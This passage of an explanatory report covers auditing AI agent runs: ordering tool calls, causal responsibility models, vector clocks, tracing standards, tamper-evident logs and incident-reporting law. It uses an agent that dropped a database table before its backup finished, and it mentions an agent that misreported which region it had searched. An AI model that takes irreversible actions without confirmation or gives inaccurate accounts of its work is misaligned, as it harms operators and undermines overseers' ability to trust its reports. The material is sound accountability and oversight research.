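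To determine whether someone approved a call before it ran, the auditor needs the order of only two events, the approval and the call. If the harness holds a call back until somebody approves it, the approval must have come first, whatever the timestamps show. Otherwise the auditor has to compare timestamps and allow for clock error. The approval also has to cover that particular call. Someone who agreed at the start of the run that the agent could retire the table did not necessarily agree to dropping it during the backup.

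The transcript shows what the model had read before each request, unless a summary or a reset has removed part of it. It is harder to establish why the model made the request. Vispute and Kadam describe two runs in which an agent checks the same database component with an identical call, once because it is working through a list of components and once because it has noticed a clue in an error message. The agent's explanation may help, but Vispute and Kadam warn that it can be a rationalisation after the fact. They also mention an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its call had gone to Ashburn. The contents of the context are therefore firmer evidence than the agent's later account of them.

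Whether someone could have prevented the incident depends on the order of events mainly when somebody received a warning. If a monitoring system alerted an engineer that the backup was still running, the engineer could have stopped the drop only if the alert arrived before second 9.

### Two deletes of the same file

Lawyers often use the *but-for test*, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. Suppose two sub-agents each send a command to delete the same file. If either command had not been sent, the other would still have deleted the file, so neither counts as a cause of the deletion under this test.

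Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of *actual causation* solves this problem by also considering what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. As Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains, the analyst first builds a model, made up of variables and of equations that show how they affect each other. Here, let *P* and *Q* be 1 if the sub-agent sends its delete and 0 if not, and let *F* be 1 if the file is gone. Then

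*F* = max(*P*, *Q*)

P's delete is an actual cause of the loss if three conditions hold:

- P sent the delete, and the file is gone.
- The analyst can set some of the other variables so that *F* is 0 when *P* is 0 and 1 when *P* is 1. With *P* at 1, *F* must remain 1 even if any of the variables that carry P's effect return to their actual values.
- The proposed cause contains nothing superfluous.

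If the analyst sets *Q* to 0, whether the file is deleted depends on P alone, so P's delete is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is Q's.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a *degree of responsibility*. If the analyst has to change at least *k* other variables before the outcome depends on an act, the degree is

1 / (*k* + 1)

An act that is not a cause has degree 0. P has degree 1/2 because the analyst has to change one variable, *Q*, and Q has degree 1/2 by the same reasoning.

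This model does not represent which delete came first. To add that, the analyst needs two more variables, *H*ₚ and *H*_q, for whether P's or Q's delete was the one that removed the file. If P's came first, the equations are:

- *H*ₚ = *P*
- *H*_q = 1 if *Q* = 1 and *H*ₚ = 0, and otherwise 0
- *F* = max(*H*ₚ, *H*_q)

Q's delete is no longer a cause. To make the outcome depend on Q, the analyst has to set *P* to 0. But Q's delete did not actually remove the file, so *H*_q returns to 0 and the file survives, which violates the second condition. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, because P's delete took effect before Q's could.

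P's degree depends on which hypothetical circumstances the analyst allows. If *H*_q can stay at its actual value of 0, setting *P* to 0 is enough for the file to survive, so P's degree is 1. But in that case, Q sent its delete, P did not, and the file still survived. Chockler and Halpern point out that an analyst may reasonably exclude such a case. If so, the analyst has to set *Q* to 0 as well, and P's degree is again 1/2.

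| What happened | P's degree | Q's degree |
|---|---|---|
| Both deletes took effect together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P came first, any hypothetical case allowed | 1 | 0 |
| P came first, unreasonable cases excluded | 1/2 | 0 |

If one delete came after the other, the later one always has degree of responsibility 0, but the earlier one can have 1 or 1/2. The claim that each sub-agent bears half the responsibility if they acted together, and that the first bears all of it if they did not, is therefore only partly true. If the order is unknown, P and Q both remain candidates, because each sent a command that would have destroyed the file. The auditor cannot establish whether both were causes or only one was, and if only one, which.

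Halpern notes that a model without the order of the acts cannot distinguish a tie from a case in which one act came first. An auditor who uses such a model because the log lacks the order will get a responsibility of 1/2 for each sub-agent. This can hide the gap in the log, because the result looks like proof that the sub-agents acted at the same time.

Averaging over the possible orders has the same flaw. If P first, Q first and a tie are equally likely, P's average degree is (1 + 0 + 1/2) / 3 = 1/2, the same as for a proven tie. Reporting that P's degree ranges from 0 to 1, depending on the order, is more informative.

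Degrees of responsibility also need not add up to 1. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6 and the degrees add up to 11/6. If ten sub-agents deleted the file at the same moment, each would have a degree of 1/10. A company could reduce the degree of each of its agents by running more of them, so degrees are a poor basis for dividing compensation.

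The result can even depend on how the analyst writes the equations. *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?* (Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani, 2017) discusses two lamps controlled by three switches, each with three positions. The first lamp is on when at least two switches share a position, and the second is on when at least one position is unused. These conditions are logically equivalent, but when one switch differs from the other two, a later version of Halpern's definition counts that switch as a cause of the second lamp being on and not of the first lamp being on. An auditor who reports a degree of responsibility should therefore publish the model used to calculate it.

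When two calls delete the same file, their order may be easy to recover. A file system normally returns an error when a command tries to delete a file that no longer exists, so a "not found" result identifies the later delete even without timestamps. But some commands suppress this error, so both deletes appear to have succeeded.

### Assigning blame from program and component logs

Other researchers have developed methods that start from logs. Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015), in *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, study programs that exchange messages and together violate a security rule. Their method has two phases:

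1. Find a minimal set of opening steps from the programs' logs that guarantees the violation, however the rest of the run unfolds.
2. Replace some of these steps with dummies that let the program continue but return arbitrary values. A minimal set of real steps that still guarantees the violation is a cause.

In an example from Datta and colleagues, a user asks three notaries whether a key belongs to a server and accepts the majority's answer. All three falsely vouch for an attacker's key, and the attacker obtains the user's password. Two false answers would have been enough, so the method finds three causes, each with a different pair of notaries. Each cause also includes the user's program, which followed its instructions and sent the password. Datta and colleagues therefore separate cause from blame. To assign blame, an auditor excludes the programs that behaved as they were supposed to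 and those whose deviations were harmless.

The method requires the order of steps within each program and a record of which message each program received from which sender, but it does not require a total order. Turns and call identifiers can supply much of this information for agents. The method also requires the programs themselves, because the analyst must work out what they would have done in other circumstances. For a language model, that would probably mean rerunning it many times.

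Datta and colleagues limit their method to rules whose verdict stays the same when unconnected steps in different programs swap order. They acknowledge that in a race the order itself may be a cause, but they leave such cases aside. The rule for the table job, that B must end before D starts, falls outside this limit. The backup ends in one program and the drop starts in another, and if no completion notice arrives in between, no message connects the two events.

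A slightly different rule would fall within the limit. It would forbid the agent to request the drop until it has received notice that the backup is complete. The agent's own record contains both the request and the notice, so an auditor can prove a violation without a clock. An agent that requested the drop before receiving notice would break this rule even if the backup finished in time.

In *A General Trace-Based Framework of Logical Causality* (2013) and *A general framework for blaming in component-based systems* (2015), Gregor Gössler and Daniel Le Métayer analyse a single failed run by asking what would have happened if a particular component had behaved correctly. One of their aims is to determine the liability of the companies that supplied the components.

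*Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Gössler and Aştefănoaei, 2014) gives a method for deciding whether a component's fault caused a failure without a total order of events across components. The analyst first uses Lamport's happened-before relation to identify everything the fault could have influenced, then replaces that part of the run with behaviour that would have been possible if the component had worked correctly. If the failure disappears in every resulting run, the fault was a cause. The method requires a separate trace and a specification for each component.

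Their extension to real-time systems also needs the delays between steps. In one example, three processes take turns using a shared resource. The second should start at time 3 or 4 but starts at time 2, before the first has released the resource. The third should wait until at least time 7 but starts at time 6, when the resource is free. Both processes break their specifications, but only the second causes a collision. The processes start in the right order, so a list sorted by start time would look normal, as it did in the table job.

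Gössler and Aştefănoaei also explain how assuming too much order can lead an analyst to blame components whose faults did no harm. The earlier method can represent time only by treating each passing moment as a message between all components, so almost everything after a fault appears to depend on it. An auditor makes the same mistake by assuming that each log entry influenced all later ones. *Causality analysis and fault ascription in component-based systems* (2020) presents a newer framework that covers concurrent runs and incomplete observations from several places, which is closer to what agents' logs contain.

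### Responsibility of a group

*Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems (Extended Abstract)* (Dimitrova, Majumdar and Prabhu, 2019) distinguishes two questions about failures in which several components are at fault. The first is whether correct behaviour by some of those components would have prevented the failure, despite the faults of the others. The second is whether the same components' faults would have been enough to produce the failure, even if the others had behaved correctly.

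Suppose neither P nor Q should have deleted the file:

| Components examined | Would correct behaviour have prevented the loss? | Were their faults enough to cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| P alone | No | Yes |
| Q alone | No | Yes |
| P and Q together | Yes | Yes |

These answers are the same whichever delete came first. If one company operated both sub-agents, the auditor can hold it responsible for the loss without knowing the order. The order matters if two companies operated them and the auditor has to decide which one is responsible.

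Which steps count as causes can depend as much on the definition of cause as on the order of the steps. Künnemann (2017), in *Sufficient and necessary causation are dual*, points out that Datta and colleagues' definition captures sufficient causes, while Halpern's later definition captures necessary ones. Two auditors who agree on every fact about the run could therefore disagree about what caused the incident, so they should state which kind of cause they mean.

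### Four explanations for the early drop

At least four different errors could have made the drop start seven seconds into the backup, with 32 seconds still to go:

| What went wrong | What the model's context shows | What to check elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not wait | The backup's status is "running", and no completion notice arrived before the drop request | Whether the instructions required the model to wait |
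| The harness ran sequential requests together | The model requested the backup and the drop in one turn, before it saw either result | The harness's settings and what its documentation promised |
| The backup tool reported success too soon | A result states that the backup is complete | When the backup really ended |
| A person approved the drop without checking | The model asked for permission, or the harness asked on its behalf | What the person saw before approving |

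In the version of the incident described earlier, B's result had the status "running" when the model requested D, which suggests the first explanation. How serious the model's error was depends on its instructions. If they required it to wait for a completion notice, the model broke them. If they only listed the steps, and the tool's description did not mention background jobs, the people who wrote the instructions and the description share responsibility.

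If the harness ran the calls in parallel, the model's request may still have been reasonable. Under a harness that runs such calls one at a time, the model could safely request a backup and a drop in the same turn, provided that each tool returned only when its work was done and the harness stopped if the backup failed. If an operator moved the agent to a harness that starts all the calls at once, without changing the agent's instructions, the operator's decision would explain the incident better than anything the model did.

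A false report of success also changes the assessment of the model, which requested the drop too early only because another component gave it false information. *A Hybrid Approach to Causality Analysis* finds that considering components' inputs and outputs helps avoid blaming one component for a fault that another induced. Here the auditor does need clock times, to show that the backup was still running when the tool reported success. The gap is at least 32 seconds, so a small clock error would not affect the finding.

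Chockler and Halpern provide a way to express this difference. Their *degree of blame* is the average degree of responsibility over the situations that someone considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely each one seemed. In their example, a child is about to throw a stone at a bottle and considers four situations equally likely:

- The bottle is already broken (degree 0).
- Her stone and another child's will hit it together (1/2).
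- Her stone will hit first (1).
- The other child will not throw (1).

The degree of blame is (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 5/8. It falls to 1/2 if the analyst excludes the kind of unreasonable case described above.

For the table job, suppose 99% of the backup tool's past success reports were correct. Dropping the table after such a report would cause a loss in only 1% of cases, so the degree of blame would be 0.01, even though the drop has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the loss that occurred. If the status was instead "running", and 70% of backups with that status were still unfinished seven seconds later, the degree of blame would be 0.7.

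It is unclear whether a language model has beliefs that could supply these probabilities. An auditor can avoid the problem by using the probabilities supported by the information in the model's context. Chockler and Halpern draw a similar distinction for a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 based on what the doctor knew, but it may be high based on what the doctor should have known. The same distinction applies to a person who approved the drop. If the approval screen displayed only the table's name, the person had little information on which to base the decision, and the screen's designer may bear more of the blame.

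These explanations can also be true together. If the model did not wait and a person then approved the drop without checking it, either of them could have prevented the loss by acting correctly, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. However, Chockler and Halpern stress that their definitions leave out intentions and available alternatives, both of which matter for moral responsibility.

### Is the order itself the cause?

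One could argue that in a race the order *is* the cause, so a log that doesn't preserve the order can't show the cause. The table job is a strong example. Suppose that in all ten good runs the agent had also launched the backup in the background and dropped the table without waiting, but the backup had always finished just in time. The model, its instructions, its requests and the harness's settings would have been the same in all eleven runs, and only the timing would have been different in the run that lost data. If the backup had finished before the drop in that run, the data would have survived, so the order passes the but-for test.

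The opposing view is that whoever allowed the unsynchronised writes is responsible, regardless of which write came first. Suppose two sub-agents read the same version of a configuration file. One adds a firewall rule, the other changes a timeout, and each writes the whole file back. The later write erases the other sub-agent's change. Neither sub-agent could see the other's actions or control the order. A check that rejected writes based on an outdated version would have prevented the loss in either order, so the responsibility lies with whoever left out that check.

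Whether the order of the writes counts as a cause depends on how the auditor describes the harm. If the harm is the loss of a change, the order did not cause it, because one of the two changes to the configuration file would have been lost in either order. But the order did determine which change was lost. If an attacker later got in because the firewall rule was missing, the order was a cause of the break-in, since the rule would have survived if the sub-agent that added it had written last.

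The example also shows that the damage can be evidence of the order of steps when the log doesn't record it. If only these two sub-agents wrote to the file and the firewall rule is missing, the one that changed the timeout must have written last. The damage is weaker evidence in the table job, where a full disk could also have left the backup incomplete.

The table job makes it hard to hold that only the missing safeguard matters. A harness that blocked table drops during backups would have prevented the loss. But the harness lacked that safeguard in the ten good runs too, so its absence explains why the loss was possible but not why it happened in the eleventh run. Halpern describes a similar legal distinction between causes and conditions. Lightning causes a forest fire, while the oxygen in the air is normally only a condition.

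What counts as normal depends partly on rules and standards. In Halpern's example, a seat belt breaks in a crash and someone dies. The belt may be a cause of the death if it did not meet the legal standard, but if it met the standard and broke under extreme force, people would blame the circumstances of the crash. By the same reasoning, a missing safeguard is more than a background condition if the company's procedures or a contract required it. The auditor has to read those documents to find this out, but does not need to know the order of the steps.

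The harness's designers may also have included a safeguard that another component defeated. If the harness waited for the backup tool to report success, but the tool reported it before the backup was complete, the designers had not allowed unsynchronised writes. Blaming them would overlook the fault in the backup tool.

A later act can reduce the responsibility of whoever created the danger. Halpern mentions a legal example in which Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law treats Anne's act as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he did it on purpose. Similarly, if an attacker deliberately timed a command to exploit a missing lock, the people who forgot the lock might be less responsible, although a contract that required them to guard against such attacks could change that. Because the result depends on the attacker's intention, the auditor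 would need evidence of it beyond the order of the two acts.

The argument that the order is the cause is therefore right only about cases where the harm would have occurred in one order but not the other, and the order cannot be determined from the damage or any other record. In those cases, the auditor cannot prove that the race caused the harm, but may still be able to prove that the agent acted without confirmation or that the operator left out a required safeguard. Such findings can justify holding someone responsible for creating the risk, though not necessarily for the loss.

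### Finding the pairs that matter

An auditor rarely needs to order a whole run. A run with 266 tool calls has more than 35,000 pairs of calls, and most of them have no bearing on who is responsible. The following procedure finds the ones that do:

1. **State the finding precisely.** "The drop started before the backup ended" names two events that the auditor can look for. "The agent acted too early" does not.
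2. **Compare the best and worst cases.** Among the orders that the evidence allows, find the one most favourable to the person or component under suspicion and the one least favourable. If the finding is the same in both, stop looking for evidence of order.
3. **Find the pairs that make the difference.** Start with possible collisions over shared data, then add approvals, warnings and completion notices.
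4. **Look for evidence about those pairs only.** Try evidence that needs no clock first, such as error messages and version numbers.
5. **Report what remains open.** If the order is still unknown, give the finding for each possible order.

The transcript of the incident run leaves only the backup's end time uncertain. To attribute the loss, the auditor only has to find out whether the backup ended before the drop started, and can request the database server's records for those two events. Whether the backup ended before the verification is irrelevant to the rule, and whether it ended before the notification does not affect who caused the loss, although it would matter if the agent had told the owner that the backup was complete.

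An auditor should compare the best and worst cases before examining individual pairs. Suppose the agent started two backups, either of which would have been enough to restore the table, and it is unknown whether each finished before the drop started. If the auditor assumes that both finished in time and then reverses the order of one backup and the drop, the other backup still saves the data. The same is true for the other backup, so neither order seems to matter. But if both backups were unfinished when the drop started, the data may be lost. As with the two deletes, changing one event at a time cannot reveal a cause that has a substitute.

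If P and Q belong to different operators and no evidence establishes which delete came first, the auditor can report that both sent an unauthorised delete, that either delete would have destroyed the file, and that the records do not show which one did. A court or a contract may have a rule for dividing the cost, but the auditor should not present that division as a finding about what happened.

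## What to record so that the order can be proved

An auditor who has to infer the order of steps is usually making up for records that nobody kept. In the incident run, the transcript left open whether the backup (B) had ended before the drop (D) started, and one extra entry for the end of the backup would have settled it. Five kinds of record would replace most of the inference described so far:

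| Record | What it settles | Main cost | What it still leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, return and end of work for each call | Whether two steps overlapped | One or two more entries per call | Whether overlapping steps affected each other |
| Turn and parent identifiers | Which results came before which requests, and who launched a sub-agent | A few bytes per entry | The order of calls within a turn |
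| Contents of the model's context at each request | What the model could have known | Storage and privacy | Which parts the model relied on |
| Version read and written for each shared file or row | The order of writes to one item, and which write each read saw | Tools and data stores must support versions | The order of changes to different items |
| Identifier of each message sent and read | Which messages could have influenced which acts | An entry for every read | Whether the reader acted on the message |

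Logging the start and finish of each call separately adds little data. A run with 266 tool calls, the average in the long coding runs mentioned earlier, would need 266 more entries, or about 130 kilobytes if each takes half a kilobyte. Recording the end of background work is harder, because the harness has to keep tracking a job after the call that launched it has returned.

If the backup tool also logged the table's version when it began and when it finished, an auditor could see directly whether the table had changed or disappeared in between.

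With message identifiers, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack would have had to do much less searching for writers and readers. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose a shared layer that carries exchanges between agents and produces audit events. This layer can log only what passes through it, but the agents in that attack also exchanged files through outside services.

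### What the model had read at each call

Some agent frameworks save a snapshot of the agent's whole state at every step. Vispute and Kadam point out that each snapshot repeats all the earlier messages. If every turn adds the same amount of text, the snapshots from a 242-turn run contain 1 + 2 + … + 242 = 29,403 turns' worth of text, about 120 times as much as storing each turn once.

A harness can avoid this by storing each message once and logging the identifiers of the messages included in each request to the model. It also has to log any summary that replaces older messages, because later requests no longer include the originals.

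Vispute and Kadam also propose three loggers that run outside the agent's control. The first copies every request to a tool server and every response, the second logs each shell command before it runs, and the third records file changes. A script then compares these logs with the agent's own record and reports how well they match.

The three loggers differ in how useful they are for establishing the order of steps. The shell logger records only when a command starts, so if a backup ran as a shell command, the log would have no end time for it. The file watcher could partly make up for this, since a change to the backup file at second 40 would show that the tool was still writing long after the drop.

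### Vector clocks

Accurate times show whether steps overlapped, but not whether one could have influenced another. *Vector clocks*, which Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern developed independently in the late 1980s, record Lamport's happened-before relation directly. Each process keeps a list of counters, one for every process in the system, and follows three rules:

- At each event of its own, it adds 1 to its own counter.
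- It attaches its whole list to every message it sends.
- When it receives a message, it raises any of its counters that are lower than those in the message, then adds 1 to its own.

Writing *V*(*a*) for the list at event *a*, event *a* happened before event *b* exactly when

*V*(*a*)ₖ ≤ *V*(*b*)ₖ for every process *k*, and *V*(*a*) ≠ *V*(*b*)

Suppose a main agent M has one sub-agent, P, make the backup and another, Q, drop the table. The lists give the counters of M, P and Q in that order:

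| Event | M does not wait | M waits |
|---|---|---|
| M asks P for a backup | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| P receives the request and starts | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| P finishes and sends a report | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| M receives the report | After the drop | (2, 2, 0) |
| M tells Q to drop the table | (2, 0, 0) | (3, 2, 0) |
| Q receives the instruction and drops the table | (2, 0, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |

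When M waits, every counter in (1, 2, 0) is at most as high as the matching one in (3, 2, 1), so the end of the backup happened before the drop. When M does not wait, the lists are (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). M's counter is higher in the second and P's is higher in the first, so neither event happened before the other. This proves that Q dropped the table before any news of the finished backup had reached it, directly or through M. Clock times are needed to prove that the backup was still running.

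The lists grow with the number of processes because each needs a separate counter for every process, to record how many of that process's events came before the current one. Bernadette Charron-Bost proved in 1991 that shorter lists cannot represent every possible case. For the 1,200 or so agents on the message board, a list with eight bytes per counter would take 9.6 kilobytes, and attaching one to each of the 70,000 messages and files would add about 670 megabytes. Software can reduce this by sending only the counters that have changed since the last message to the same recipient.

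Agents also don't fully fit the method's assumptions. In Lamport's sense, a process does one thing at a time, so a harness that runs three calls at once needs a separate counter for each. Otherwise, the clock would put the calls in a meaningless order. Sub-agents that start during the run also need new counters.

The clock also doesn't record influence through shared data, such as any effect of Q's drop on P's backup, unless the database keeps a list too and exchanges it with P and Q.

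### What OpenTelemetry records

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It records each operation as a *span* with a start time, an end time and an identifier. A span can have one parent, such as the agent run that a tool call belongs to, and *links* to any number of other spans. A harness could record the table job's dependencies exactly by linking the span for the drop to the spans for the backup and the verification.

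In the OpenTelemetry standard, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each call in which a model generates a response or requests a tool. Tool calls have their own spans. Greptime's history of the conventions (2026) lists details of tool calls among the additions in version 1.38 and a span for whole workflows among those in version 1.41.

The conventions are still changing. They moved to their own repository in June 2026, and according to TrueFoundry, that repository had no official release by 21 August. Their status there was still "Development", so an auditor should check which version a trace follows before relying on its field names.

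By default, a trace may lack the most important evidence in the incident run, because recording prompts and responses is opt-in, according to OpenObserve. Without them, the trace would show that the model ran after the backup returned and before the drop, but not that the backup's result had the status "running".

The backup's span would also be misleading if it ended when the call returned, because it would last about one second instead of 39. The developer has to keep the span open until the backup finishes, or add another span for the background job and link the two.

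Two tool calls with the same parent may have run in sequence or in parallel, and only their times can show which. Links are optional, so a missing link proves nothing. Many operators keep only a sample of their traces to save money, and the sample may not include the run with the incident.

### Hash-chained logs

These records help only if any alteration to them can be detected. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a logger that makes alterations detectable. Each entry covers one action and has fields for the proposed call, the policy checks, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the information used, the software versions and who delegated the task.

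The entries form a chain through a hash function *H*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Each entry *e*ᵢ contains the fingerprint of the one before:

*e*ᵢ.prev = *H*(*e*ᵢ₋₁)

If someone edits an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. In tests on a log of 10,000 events, this chain of fingerprints alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry stores that entry's fingerprint.

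The recorder closes this gap by combining the fingerprints of every 100 entries into a single value with a *Merkle tree*, a tree of hashes. But someone who controls the machine could rewrite an entry and recalculate everything after it, producing a different but internally consistent log. The recorder therefore publishes a value for each batch on a public blockchain, so a rewritten log would not match them. At one event per second, entries would wait up to 100 seconds for this protection.

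The cost is small:

| Version | Median time per event | Slowest 1% of events take at least | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 0.03 ms | 272 |
| Structured entries | 6.0 µs | 0.01 ms | 476 |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 0.08 ms | 477 |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| With signed blockchain entries | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, which is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than plain logging. The paper's abstract describes the totals as the amount added. Publishing the values would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain. The workload was synthetic, but a small check with 38 events from real coding runs also found a negligible delay, about 14 microseconds more than plain logging.

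A valid chain proves that nobody has changed the entries since the recorder wrote them, but not that the steps happened in that order. The recorder's single writer puts concurrent calls into one sequence as they complete. If the backup had returned at once with the status "running", the recorder would have written L B V D N, the same misleading list as before, and the chain would still pass every check.

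Entries can also carry an optional tag that groups concurrent calls. About 15% of the events in the synthetic workload ran concurrently. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured speed, cost, tamper detection and searches, but not how well an auditor could recover which steps had overlapped. They say the plain log failed to reconstruct a causal chain because it had no hash pointers. However, a hash pointer points only to the previous entry, which may be unrelated to the current one.

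When one agent delegates a task to another, the entry in the second agent's log includes the hash of the entry in the first agent's log. Nobody can calculate the hash of an entry that does not exist yet, so the hash proves which entry came first without relying on a clock.

The chain also cannot show that the log is complete or true. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry, and an attacker who has taken over the machine can write false entries from then on. The falsified entries in the OpenAI transcripts would have passed the check if they were false when first written.

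### Recording a graph during the run

The dependency graphs discussed so far come from logs, after the run. So does Graphectory, a system that Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe as building a graph of an agent's actions from its raw record. A system can instead record a graph while the agents work. In the one that Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *CAIRN*, present, agents coordinate through a shared graph of *facts*, which are findings, and *intents*, which are planned investigations. An agent called the Reasoner proposes intents, and each must cite at least one existing fact. Other agents, called Workers, carry out the intents and publish what they find as new facts. The graph's arrows are

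*E* = {(*f*, *i*) : intent *i* cites fact *f*} ∪ {(*i*, *f*) : intent *i* produced fact *f*}

Except for the arrow into the final goal, every arrow leads from an older node to a newer one, so the graph has no loops. In one run on a hard mathematics problem, two overlapping investigations each checked the same pair of prime numbers. A later intent cited both findings and produced the value used in the answer. An auditor with an ordinary log would have had to infer the connection between these steps.

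The graph is also far shorter than the raw record. The requests and responses of two runs took up 130 and 256 megabytes, which Xu and colleagues consider too much for a person to practically read in full. They reviewed 16 graphs by hand and found them useful for tracing how agents reused findings and corrected errors, but they did not test whether the graphs make reviewers faster or more accurate.

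On 12 mathematics problems, CAIRN used an average of 13.4 million tokens and took 27 minutes, while a single agent used 2.8 million and took 53 minutes. On 40 hacking tasks, CAIRN used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent and was slightly slower. Much of the extra token use probably came from exploring several directions at once, so these figures don't measure the overhead of recording a graph by itself.

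An arrow from a fact to an intent records what the Reasoner cited, which may differ from what influenced it. The Reasoner receives a snapshot of the whole graph, so a fact it did not cite could still have affected its decision. Facts are agents' own reports, so they may be wrong.

The graph omits individual tool calls, so if one Worker made the backup and dropped the table as part of the same intent, the graph would not show which came first. If the table drop were a separate intent, an auditor could check whether it cited a fact stating that the backup was complete.

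### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main duties to log or report are these:

| Duty | Applies from | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12: automatic logs for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | – |
| EU AI Act, Article 73: reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, but see below | 15 days at most, less for some incidents |
| California, SB 53: reports of critical safety incidents | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
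| New York, RAISE Act: reports of critical safety incidents | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |

None of them asks for a record of which steps ran concurrently or which influenced which.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor how a system operates. It requires start and end times only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, and only for each use, not each step. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the Act also does not require cryptographic protection for the logs.

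Amendments that the European Union adopted on 8 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's logging duty to 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The amendments left other dates unchanged, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains, so Article 73 formally applies already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed the rules that define them, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty under Article 55 to document and report serious incidents without undue delay.

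Under Article 73, a provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The link concerns the system as a whole, so a provider could meet the requirement without knowing the order of the system's steps. The article also allows an incomplete first report, followed by a full one.

The two American laws require even less. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the California statute requires a report to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same four items for New York. Both laws are aimed at severe incidents with frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists a loss of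 control that leads to injury or major property damage as one such incident, so the loss of one database table would rarely count.

The deadlines run from different moments. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Before the final amendments, New York's 72 hours started when the developer determined that an incident had occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, kept the 72-hour limit, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

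A 72-hour deadline may be too short to reconstruct a complicated run. The outside investigators at OpenAI still lacked exact times for most actions after six days, whereas Hugging Face, whose log had clock times, rebuilt its timeline within hours. So a developer who expects to meet such a deadline needs to record times during the run.

Some evidence may disappear before the deadline starts. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity 11 days after its agents had begun using the message board. By then, OpenClaw's clean-up routine would have deleted the start and end entries from the first days. Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office can order some companies to retain data, but they cannot retain what a harness has deleted. Operators therefore have to set longer retention periods in advance and suspend automatic deletion as soon as they suspect an incident.

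The first report can keep to what the transcript alone establishes, such as that the agent requested the drop without confirmation of the backup, and mark the rest as unknown until the server's records arrive.
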